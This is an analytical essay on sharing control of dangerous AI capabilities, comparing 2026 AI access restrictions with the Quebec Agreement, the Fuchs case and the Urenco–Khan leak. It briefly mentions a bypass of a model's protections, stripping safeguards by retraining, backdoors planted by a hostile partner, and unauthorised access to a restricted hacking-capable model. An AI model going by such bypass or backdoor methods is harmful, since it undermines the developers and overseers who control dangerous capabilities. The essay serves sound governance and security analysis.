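# What co-development partnerships reveal about sharing control over dangerous AI capabilities

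## Joint development, decision rights and leakage

In joint development, two or more states or companies build a technology together under an agreement that divides the cost, the work and the control. Governments have used it for the atomic bomb, uranium enrichment and fusion research, and companies have used it for jet engines. Even rivals sometimes choose it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives several reasons, including that some risks cross borders and no state can manage them alone, and that some projects, such as the fusion reactor ITER, cost more than any one member can pay.

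Researchers have proposed the same arrangement for advanced artificial intelligence, usually as an international laboratory with the sole right to build the most powerful models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review several such plans in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and observe that many existing international initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. A joint laboratory would be a firmer arrangement, but it may be hard to bind its members to safety rules without giving each of them the dangerous technology.

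Giving members enough access to share control of a joint project makes leakage harder to prevent. Members need to see some of the work to check whether the others keep the rules, and they have little reason to fund a project they cannot see. But a member that sees everything can leave and use what it has learned to build the same thing at home, outside the project's rules.

### A dangerous capability and a restricted release

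A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause severe harm if misused or left uncontrolled. The clearest current case is finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not make generally available because of its skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access would instead go to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Mythos Preview had by then found thousands of serious flaws. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.

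Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Mythos Preview on vulnerable test networks and observed multi-stage attacks that would take human professionals days. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the input or code that uses the flaw to break in. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, and estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months.

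The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of high-severity and critical flaws on record in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But the programme came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The danger was therefore real but narrower than the announcement implied. The model's seven-month lead also limits what withholding it can achieve, because other developers would match it before the end of 2026 if the trend holds.

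Anthropic built the Glasswing model alone. Its partners use the model through cloud services and have no vote over it, so the project is not joint development. In October 2026 the company began moving the partners into a three-tier access programme that also covers later models, including Claude Mythos 5.1. Glasswing is a useful starting point because it shows how little a developer can share and still give others the benefit of a dangerous capability.

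### What partners can share, and what they can take back

Partners in advanced AI can share five things: access to a model, its weights, training know-how, chips, and test results. The giver can take back only some of these.

Use of a model is the easiest kind of access to withdraw. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how a developer that hosts a model can monitor requests, limit them, cut off a user, update the protections or shut the model down. In June 2026, Anthropic had just released two versions of a stronger model, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for trusted partners, when the US government imposed export controls on both. The order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check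 nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government let a set of American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic could stop and restart the service for a very large number of people, but it could not take back what they had already learned from it, such as the location of a flaw.

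Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy and the necessary chips can run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats their public release as irreversible. Hosting sites can delete the download page, but copies survive elsewhere, users can remove the model's protections by retraining it, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. Giving weights to a single partner is more limited than publishing them, and a contract can forbid further copying, but the host still loses technical control over each copy it hands over. This explains the interest in technical methods that keep a jointly owned model locked even to its owners.

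Know-how is practical knowledge that people learn by doing and that documents do not fully capture. A partner that regrets sharing it cannot take it back and can only stop sharing more, by sending visiting staff home or closing a joint team. But know-how spreads slowly, because learners need time alongside people who already have the skill.

A chip owner can count its chips, refuse to ship more and, if they are in its own building, turn them off. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports the common argument that hardware gives governments a means of control that data and algorithms do not, because it is tangible and comes from a concentrated supply chain. That control weakens once the chips are in a joint facility in a partner's country, where that country's law (host-state law) determines who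 may seize or move them.

Test results show what a model can do and sometimes how its protections fail. Once shared, they cannot be taken back, although they go out of date as models change. Sharing them can also have consequences that the person sharing them did not expect. The June export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's protections. Anthropic's later tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws, but the government had already acted on the report.

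### Who decides, and what binds

Decision rights determine who may make each kind of decision, who must consent to it and who can block it. A partnership may give each member one vote and follow the majority. It may weight the votes, for instance by how much money each member has contributed. Or it may require unanimity, which gives every member a veto.

Weighted voting often gives partners vetoes that nobody has written down, and who holds one depends on the voting threshold as well as each partner's share. If three partners hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the votes and a decision needs more than half, the largest cannot pass anything alone, but it can block any decision because the other two together have only 50 per cent. If the threshold rises to 75 per cent, the partner with 30 per cent also gains a veto, because the others together have only 70. The partner with 20 per cent has no veto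 in either case.

The rule's default matters just as much. Unanimity lets the most cautious member halt a training run if the run needs the partners' approval to continue, but it lets the least cautious member keep the run going if it continues until the partners agree to stop it. No voting rule can stop a member that already holds a copy of the weights from running them on its own computers.

A decision to be careful also has to be binding, meaning that a partner cannot lawfully ignore it and someone else has the power to enforce it. A pledge is not binding in this sense. After the June episode, Anthropic promised the US government early access to new models, prompt warning of serious ways to bypass the models' protections, and computing power for joint research. These promises are substantial, but the company named nobody with the power to enforce them.

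A court or arbitrator can hold the parties to a contract, but the usual remedy is money after the breach, which does little good if the breach has released something that no one can recall. Outsiders endangered by the breach normally cannot sue under the contract. A treaty binds states under international law, but many treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice, and many lack a court with authority over the members. A treaty generally binds private companies only when a member state turns it into national law.

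A licence condition is a rule that a government attaches to its permission to do something, and the government can refuse the permission, withdraw it or punish a breach. Anthropic's dealings with Washington in 2026 show how an objection differs from such a condition. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports, citing an anonymous official, that the White House had told Anthropic it opposed the expansion because of concerns about security and computing capacity. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that computing capacity was not a constraint and that talks about adding more parties were continuing.

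In June, by contrast, officials asked Anthropic to pause the release of its newest models and, when it did not, the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The letter set financial and civil penalties for failing to comply, and access to the models ended that night. Anthropic complied but disagreed, arguing that governments should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

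A licence is therefore the strongest of these instruments, but one state controls it, which is a problem for joint development. Foreign customers lost access to the models in June without any say. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) presents the episode as a warning to foreign governments and companies against building their future on American AI. The government of the country hosting a joint AI project's computers could cut off the partners as Washington cut off Anthropic's customers, whatever their agreement said about votes.

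### Four channels of leakage

Information control is the set of rules and barriers that determine which partner learns what. Leakage occurs when sensitive knowledge reaches a partner or outsider those rules were meant to exclude. In Glasswing, a small example of good information control, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of the details of flaws that had not yet been fixed. The hash does not reveal the details to attackers, but anyone can check the details against it once they are public.

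The first channel for leakage is documents, such as drawings, code and laboratory notes. In AI, these include model weights, although the weights file is also the finished product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

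People are the second source of leakage, because they have both know-how and access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's report that members of a private online chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practice, which hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's systems, and The Next Web adds that the company had no evidence so far of a wider impact.

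The intruders were able to use the model, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they obtained its weights. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at some 40 companies probably had access. His argument from the number of people is persuasive, but his further claim that China must already have broken in is a guess.

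Hardware is the third channel, because a partner that receives a machine can take it apart. One answer is black-box supply, in which the user may run a working component but not open or copy it. A hosted AI model works in much the same way. Black-box supply makes it harder to check what goes on inside. Nuclear safeguards, which use inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, bring outsiders into plants whose owners want to keep the design secret.

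The last channel is help given for safety. It is the most awkward one because a safety partnership exists to provide that help. Bucknall and colleagues note that some safety methods also make models more capable, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They also warn that testing whether a model could assist with nuclear or biological weapons can expose secret information to the other side, and that joint work gives a hostile partner the chance to plant a hidden backdoor in shared systems. They think the danger varies a good deal by subject, and that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals.

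### Learning from earlier partnerships

The same three questions apply to partnerships as different as those that built bombs, engines and satellites: who could decide or stop what, which duties were binding, and what leaked and how.

The answers will be incomplete. Undetected leaks go uncounted, so every tally is a minimum, and a record with no known leaks may mean strong barriers or weak detection. Partnerships that lasted have left archives and official histories, while many that fell apart early have left little, which makes joint development look more durable than it is. Hatz gathers further cautions from scholars of the nuclear case. Nobody can rerun the wartime bomb project with a different voting rule to compare the results. There is also only one nuclear age to learn from, and its records may be biased.

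AI differs from the older technologies most in how easily it can be copied. A stolen centrifuge design is worth little without a plant, special materials and skilled staff, which take years to assemble. Model weights can be copied like any other file and run on chips that their buyer may already own. Hatz reports that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Failures to protect the older technologies are therefore better evidence about AI than successes. A barrier that failed to protect a technology that needed a factory is unlikely to protect a file, but where a barrier seemed to succeed, the lack of a factory may have prevented the spread instead.

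The comparison is still useful. Hatz argues that we can learn from discovering why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and the differences do not apply to everything partners share. Training know-how is much more like the older cases than weights are, because people hold it and take it with them when they move.

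## The wartime atomic bomb and the Quebec Agreement

The wartime atomic bomb was a joint project of the United States, Britain and Canada. Britain had the early lead. In 1940 and 1941 physicists in Britain, several of them refugees from Germany and Austria, worked out that an aircraft could carry a uranium bomb, and the government started a secret programme code-named Tube Alloys. By the end of 1942 the much larger American effort, the Manhattan Project, had overtaken Tube Alloys, and American officials were telling the British less and less. Andrew Brown dates the end of this standoff to August 1943, when Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement and pooled the work.

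### What the two governments promised

The full text, which Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* reproduces, is about a page long. Each government promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or give anyone else information about it without the other's consent. In a one-sided concession, Churchill also gave up any claim to post-war industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the US President thought fair, because the United States was paying for most of the production.

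The Quebec Agreement formally gave the American and British governments a veto over each other's use of the bomb. In practice the veto restrained only the Americans, because only the United States was building the plants needed to make the bomb.

The agreement also created a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members (the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant), two British and one Canadian. The committee agreed the programme of work, allocated scarce materials and settled disputes over what the agreement meant. The agreement had no voting rule and no way to break a tie between the three Americans and the other three members. It put the committee under the governments' control, so no outside body could make either government comply.

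Canada had less power than its seat on the Combined Policy Committee suggests, because it had not signed the agreement and its consent was not needed to use the bomb. In a letter written on the day of the signing, now in the Churchill Archives Centre, Churchill told the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, that Roosevelt had accepted a Canadian minister, C. D. Howe, as a member.

The rules for sharing information depended on its type. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could share everything. Scientists could share information freely with colleagues in the other country working on the same part of the problem. The two sides would share information on designing, building and operating large plants through special arrangements, approved by the committee, where these would help finish the project as early as possible.

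That last test favoured the Americans, who had the large plants and could judge what British help was worth. They took about twenty members of the British mission into Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Others worked on enriching uranium, or raising its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In December 1943 and January 1944, British scientists met in New York with the firm designing the main American enrichment plant. But the Americans kept the mission out of Hanford, the site in Washington State where reactors produced plutonium, the other material that can be used to make a bomb.

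The British had cause to worry about what would happen after the war. The only reason for sharing plant information was to finish the bomb sooner, and that reason would no longer apply once the bomb was ready.

### Britain's consent in July 1945

Britain exercised its right of consent once. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record that at the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test explosion, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson stated that the British government concurred in the use of the weapon against Japan. He added that Churchill might wish to discuss the matter with President Truman when they met in Germany. The committee noted the agreement and then discussed how much Truman should tell Stalin.

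American officials evidently treated British consent as a requirement, since they obtained it and recorded it. Britain never refused, so no one knows whether a refusal would have stopped them. The bombs, aircraft and crews were all American, and Britain could have done little more than protest.

### A secret agreement and a public law

In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note promising that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April. According to the U.S. State Department, the responsible American officials then had no authenticated text, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

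In November 1945 Truman, Mackenzie King and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, signed another short paper, calling for "full and effective cooperation". Truman and Attlee disagreed almost at once about what it meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, which R. Gordon Arneson wrote for his State Department colleagues, summarises their exchange of telegrams. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own plants during the war and was now entitled to help in building them. Truman replied that the phrase applied only to basic science, that nobody had told him it covered the design of plutonium reactors, and that he would not have signed on that understanding. Attlee asked King to support the British reading, and King declined.

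The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, then put the American programme under a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Section 10 barred the exchange with other countries of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress found that effective international safeguards existed. It also gave the Commission control of data on weapons, atomic power and the production of weapons materials. In January 1947 the five commissioners told a British diplomat, Roger Makins, that the Act forbade them to continue the wartime partnership, whatever the British thought of the earlier promises.

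Congress passed the Act without knowing about the consent clause. According to *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, the first in Congress to hear of it were the members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, on 12 May 1947, nine months after the Act became law. Two leading Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were outraged to learn that a foreign government could veto the use of the American bomb. Hickenlooper wrote to the Secretary of State that the arrangement was "intolerable". A week earlier the committee had learned that half of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, the main source, was going to Britain.

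The agreement was therefore weak from the start. The plants were in the United States, so American law was what mattered. Roosevelt had made the agreement without a Senate vote, and under American law a later statute overrides a promise of that kind. Because the agreement was secret, nobody in Congress could object that the bill would break it, which removed the one political defence it might have had. Britain's treaty record, UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration*, gives 19 August 1943 as the date it came into force, but the British government did not publish the text until 1954.

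Telling Congress about the agreement in 1946 might have won Britain an exception to the Act's limits on sharing information, but Britain would probably have lost its veto. Churchill later reported that McMahon had told him the Act would not have passed if Congress had known of the agreement. But the senators who learned of the veto in 1947 set about removing it.

### What Britain gave up in 1948

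By late 1947 the Americans needed Britain's ore stockpile and its share of Congo production, without which their plants could run at only a fraction of capacity. The British wanted American information, although Makins had conceded that they could manage without it and that it would mainly save them time, money and effort.

Britain also needed American money. Congress was about to debate the Marshall Plan, the aid programme for European recovery. Defense Secretary James Forrestal recorded in his *Memorandum of Conversation* of November 1947 that Vandenberg might propose conditions on aid to Britain if the talks failed. The State Department had rejected a direct trade of aid for ore, but the British negotiators knew that Congress might intervene.

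The three governments reached an agreement on 7 January 1948. The United States would receive all the Congo ore for two years and could draw on the British stockpile if it ran short. Britain would receive information in nine areas, including health and safety, reactor materials and the design of some power reactors. The agreement, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1948, Volume I*, cancelled almost all the wartime agreements.

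| Subject | Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Understanding of January 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Use against each other | Never | No undertaking |
| Use against others | Only with mutual consent | No undertaking |
| Disclosure to others | Only with mutual consent | Only after consultation |
| Britain's commercial use | On terms set by the President | No restriction |
| Exchange of information | By kind of work, with plants decided case by case | Nine areas, within each country's laws |

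Britain gained its commercial freedom but gave up its veto. Makins had signalled a year earlier that he did not object to ending the consent clause as part of a wider settlement, which suggests that London already valued it mainly as something to trade. On the American side, Robert Lovett told the Joint Committee in his *Statement by the Under Secretary of State* that the "embarrassing" provisions were gone and that the information exchange was "heavily loaded in our favor".

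The parties again avoided a treaty. They entered the terms in the committee's minutes so they would not have to register them with the United Nations, and called them a *modus vivendi*, an interim arrangement that needed no vote in the Senate. The British and Canadians disliked the name because diplomats mostly used it for arrangements between adversaries who had to get along. This time the Joint Committee knew of the terms, but the public did not. Six years later, Churchill told the Commons that he would seek permission to publish the terms only if the opposition wished it (Hansard, 1954).

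The exchange soon narrowed. In the spring of 1948 three American scientists visited British laboratories, and one of them, Walter Zinn, was startled to hear that the planned British reactors were meant to produce plutonium. Commissioner Lewis Strauss objected that cooperation should rest on an equal exchange, and asked what Britain could offer in return for information that would help it make weapons. By September 1949 the British were complaining that exchange in some of the nine areas had never begun.

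### Klaus Fuchs and the partner's vetting

The most damaging known leak from the partnership came through the British mission. Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, recruited him to the British bomb project in 1941. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a post on a research blog, dates the start of his work to May, some months before he had full clearance. MI5 files show that the British security service had doubts about him. *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) uses those files to trace how Fuchs won his clearance anyway, with Peierls vouching for him. Britain was short of physicists and put winning the war first.

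Klaus Fuchs offered his services to the Russians in 1942, according to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*. He had therefore been spying for a year when the Quebec Agreement opened the American project to British staff, and he continued after crossing the Atlantic at the end of 1943. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, accepted the British Supply Mission's assurance that British security had cleared every member of the mission, so the Americans did not vet Fuchs themselves.

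Some British officials knew more than they passed on. BBC News quotes a Major Garrett, who advised in 1944 that it did not seem "desirable to mention his proclivities" to the American authorities. The Quebec Agreement governed what the two governments disclosed, but it did not require them to share doubts about a person. It also set no common standard for vetting, so the project's security depended on the more lenient partner's checks.

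Clearance also proved hard to reverse. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months in 1947, when he was working at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, and found nothing because he had broken off contact with his handlers. That November, the Atomic Energy Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, approved him to attend a Washington conference where the three countries worked out a common policy on what to keep secret.

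Another Soviet agent, the diplomat Donald Maclean, served as the Combined Policy Committee's British secretary and helped to draft the 1948 understanding. He fled to the Soviet Union in 1951.

American codebreakers eventually exposed Fuchs by reading Soviet messages. In his signed statement of 27 January 1950, reproduced in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he made his last delivery in February or March 1949. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, according to the UK government's *What's the Context?* (2020).

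The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design that Fuchs had described to his handlers. Sharing the project with Britain was only one reason it leaked, since Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, both Americans with American clearances, also passed secrets from Los Alamos. A purely American project would have lost some of the same information, but not through Fuchs, the theorist who understood it best of the three.

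### How Britain regained access

Historians often say that Britain regained American cooperation by building its own bomb, and there is much truth in this. Exclusion did not stop the British programme, partly because British scientists had already gained know-how in the United States. William Penney, who led the work on the British bomb, had joined the British mission at Los Alamos in 1944. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and its first successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. On 2 July 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the United States could share weapon designs, but only with a country that had made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. It covered weapon design and the sale of a reactor for a British submarine. Britain now had its own designs to exchange, which met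 the objection that Strauss had raised ten years earlier.

In 1949, three years before its first test, Britain came close to regaining access to American atomic information by agreeing to build less. That September American aircraft picked up debris from the Soviet test, so there was no longer an American monopoly to protect. By December Wilson was offering the British full exchange, with no closed areas, if they would limit their plants and trade their plutonium for American weapons. At the end of the month Britain accepted most of the principle, but wanted to keep some freedom to vary its programme. News of Fuchs's arrest broke on 3 February 1950, and the talks did not recover. Kassimeris and Price describe how the British government then introduced much more intrusive vetting, largely to convince the Americans that it took security seriously.

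The Soviet Union also strongly influenced the timing of the later agreement. On 25 October 1957, President Eisenhower promised to seek a change in the law, three weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and two weeks before Britain first successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. Having a bomb was not enough by itself, since France tested one in 1960 and received no comparable agreement. Britain's weapons were a legal condition for sharing, but Soviet progress made Washington willing to share. The wartime partnership and tighter British vetting help explain why Washington chose Britain.

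The new agreement restored only part of what Roosevelt had promised. Neither country may pass on to a third what it has received from the other without the other's authorisation, but neither can veto the other's use of its own weapons. Britain kept a say only over American weapons on British territory. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill had announced that any emergency use of American bases in Britain would be a joint decision.

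## Urenco and the Khan leak

The Quebec Agreement had set no common standard for vetting. But when Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands became partners in uranium enrichment in 1970, they agreed common security rules and set up a committee of governments to supervise them. In 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor, returned to Pakistan, where he became central to its enrichment programme.

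Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the operator draws off gas from nearer the middle that contains a little more uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects many of them in a cascade, with each stage enriching it further. Most power stations need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. The same machines can produce both, because the operator only has to pass the gas through more stages. A plant that has enriched natural uranium to 4 per cent has already done about three-quarters of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material.

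### A committee of governments above a company

The three governments signed their treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it came into force in July 1971. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office published the British edition as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Article I provided for joint companies, with each country entitled to an equal stake, to build and run enrichment plants. This led to Urenco, a commercial enterprise with plants at Almelo and at Capenhurst in England.

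Article III barred each government from exploiting the centrifuge commercially outside the collaboration. A government that wanted to start new commercial research had to offer the programme to the joint companies first and give them four months to accept. Article XV let a government withdraw on a year's notice once ten years had passed, but under Article XVII its duties on secrecy, inspection and peaceful use stayed in force until the three governments agreed on replacements.

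Article II created the Joint Committee, on which each government had one representative and one vote, and which took all its decisions unanimously. Its powers, listed in Article II(5), covered security and classification, the composition of the joint companies, the sites of their major plants, and any transfer of information, licences or equipment outside the three countries. Under Article II(7), the companies had to carry out its directives. The list had gaps. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) argues that the treaty gives the partners no legal power to stop Britain building a military enrichment plant.

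Requiring unanimity protected secrets when someone proposed an export, because all three governments had to approve it. But it also let a single lax government block stricter security rules.

The committee could give orders to the companies but had much less power over the governments. Article VIII sent disputes to the committee, then to the governments, and finally to arbitrators whose decision was final. But any other government could stop a case from reaching the arbitrators by objecting on security grounds, and a government accused of letting secrets escape would easily find such grounds.

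### Common rules, applied by each country

Annex II of the treaty contained the security rules. Each government had to protect its partners' papers under its own national system, to at least the minimum standards the three had agreed (paragraph 3). Each named an agency to apply the common classification policy on its territory, and the Joint Committee could call for reports from these agencies at any time (paragraph 4). A country could not lower the grading of a secret document it had received without the sender's consent (paragraph 5). Visitors to restricted areas needed clearance from their own state (paragraph 8), so the hosts still depended on a partner's vetting, as the Americans had with Fuchs.

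Paragraph 9 required a government to report the loss of classified material, or a reasonable suspicion of unauthorised disclosure, "without delay". The report went to the partner that had supplied the material or, if the material came from the joint work, to the Joint Committee. The country where the leak happened was solely responsible for investigating and prosecuting it. The other partners could submit evidence and had a right to hear the outcome.

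Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, told the House of Commons that from the beginning nationals of countries outside the partnership could see confidential information only with the Joint Committee's express agreement (Hansard, 18 December 1979). This is the rule that matters most to this case, but the published treaty does not contain it. It was probably part of the unpublished minimum standards.

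Six months earlier, in a written answer that Hansard printed on 27 June, Lamont had explained that the three governments agreed the rules and each applied them within its own territory. He also confirmed that British Nuclear Fuels, the British partner, was contributing to the capital cost of the Almelo plant, so Britain was helping to pay for a plant that only the Dutch guarded.

### Khan's work in the Netherlands

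According to TNI, a research institute in Amsterdam, Abdul Qadeer Khan moved from India to Pakistan in 1952 and left in 1961 to study in Europe, finishing with a doctorate in metallurgy in Belgium. In 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering laboratory and a subcontractor of Ultra Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch industrial partner in the project. Khan was therefore two steps removed from the joint enterprise.

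Nonproarchive's *Part 1*, a reading of a British government file on the affair, gives conflicting accounts of Khan's clearance. In one, he was cleared only for "restricted" material, the lowest grade, and FDO gave him secret documents because of a misunderstanding. In the other, the Dutch had cleared him for secret work. In both accounts, as in Lamont's, nobody asked the Joint Committee.

Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that the partners planned to produce at Almelo. The partnership created this opening, because a purely Dutch programme would have had no German design to translate. Khan spent some days in a part of the Almelo site called the "brain box", and witnesses saw him in the production area with a writing pad.

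Khan took other papers home. VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005) describes a secret government report of July 1979 and its annexes, which the Dutch radio programme Argos had obtained. FDO needed English versions of reports on how to manufacture certain parts, and Khan offered to have his wife translate them. The offer looked like a favour, and FDO knew about the arrangement all along. The reports carried Dutch gradings equivalent to the British "restricted" and "confidential". FDO's security inspector, who was also its head of personnel, later listed what the couple had translated.

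In mid-1975 Khan asked Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The British file records that Khan asked staff for such photographs and that staff received offers of trips to Pakistan. As suspicions grew that year, the Dutch took Khan off centrifuge work but did not arrest him. Lamont wrote that Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975, while VPRO reports that he was on FDO's staff until March 1976. Both dates may be right if he left the country before his job ended.

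### Purchases and letters from Pakistan

Pakistan could not build a plant from Khan's knowledge and papers alone. It had little industry that could make precision parts, so it bought them in Europe. Tam Dalyell, the Labour MP who pursued the affair in the Commons, thought Khan's knowledge of where to buy parts might have been the most important thing he took.

One early order was for steel tubes. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague to Washington, reports that Van Doorne Transmissie, a company in Tilburg, sold Pakistan 6,200 tubes suitable for centrifuge casings in 1976. The Dutch inquiry put the number at 6,500. A ministry spokesman said the company kept exporting after the government had warned it orally and in writing. Van Doorne's manager replied that the tubes were very common, and that he had learned he needed a licence only when customs officers sent back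 about 300 of them in September 1979. A ministry official conceded to the embassy that exporters did not generally need a licence for steel tubing. Khan himself visited the tube factory and kept travelling to the Netherlands after he left FDO.

Khan also wrote to former colleagues and an acquaintance. The campaign group Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB* lists include these letters among the annexes to the Dutch inquiry, along with FDO's letter of recommendation for him and a summary of FDO's own business with Pakistan. According to the British file, Khan asked Urenco staff and contractors for further information about centrifuges, sometimes through intermediaries. One Dutch contact, Henk Slebos, had visited FDO in connection with Khan's work on welding centrifuge pipes. Slebos later became a leading supplier to the Pakistani programme, and in 1985 a Dutch court sentenced him to a year in prison for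 illegal exports.

Pakistan also bought inverters, which supply the high-frequency current that centrifuge motors need. Some came from Britain, and the sale was legal at the time. Lamont told the Commons that the government had controlled exports of inverters in the relevant frequency range from 9 November 1978, and had added inverter components and equipment for making centrifuge parts early in 1979.

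### Four years without a warning

According to CTIVD (2023), the body that oversees the Dutch intelligence services, two officers of the country's security service interviewed Veerman about Khan on 9 September 1976. He told them about the drawings and the free tickets to Pakistan. By that date at the latest, the Dutch had a reasonable suspicion, which the treaty required them to report, but they did not tell the Joint Committee. The security service next interviewed Veerman in July 1979.

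The British government asked for a full report in April 1979, after press allegations. The Joint Committee first discussed the matter that June, when the Dutch presented the interim findings of an internal investigation. Lamont told the Commons in December that the Dutch had not sought approval for Khan or told the committee that he had left, and had reported the breach only long after it happened. He added that Britain had repeatedly asked why and had received no satisfactory explanation. Margaret Thatcher raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Dries van Agt, on 6 December.

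Dalyell argued that the silence had done practical harm, because if the Dutch had spoken up at once, British officials might have understood sooner why Pakistan wanted high-frequency inverters and might have stopped the sales. The argument is plausible, but British officials evidently had some of the evidence already, though not Khan's name, which would have tied Pakistan's purchases to their own project. Nonproarchive's *Pages 189-196 from FCO 96/1077* (2023) summarises a letter in which the Foreign Office asked for a chronology of what Britain had known about Pakistan's centrifuge work since 1975 or 1976. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* reports that London and Washington were tracking Pakistan's secret purchasing networks by late 1978, although the documents it describes do not mention Khan.

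### The Dutch inquiry and the trial

The Dutch government sent its report to parliament on 29 February 1980 and expressed deep regret. According to the archive site Kernenergie in Nederland, the investigators could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it to a foreign power. They thought it plausible, however, that Pakistan had obtained sensitive enrichment knowledge through him and that this saved it considerable time in building a pilot plant. The anti-nuclear group WISE International says the inquiry also found security at Urenco and FDO lax. It also says the inquiry found that Khan had smuggled out blueprints, but this goes beyond the published wording.

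The version of the report published for parliament also omitted the 4M, then the newest Dutch centrifuge design. The secret version of July 1979 concluded that Khan had been able to gather all of FDO's centrifuge knowledge and might have seen drawings for the 4M. One annex listed work he had done on the 4M, including the translation of reports from 1975. For 25 years, Dutch governments maintained that Khan had taken only outdated designs. In November 2005, ten months after the Argos broadcast, the economics minister released the main text of the secret version with some names blacked out, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2005).

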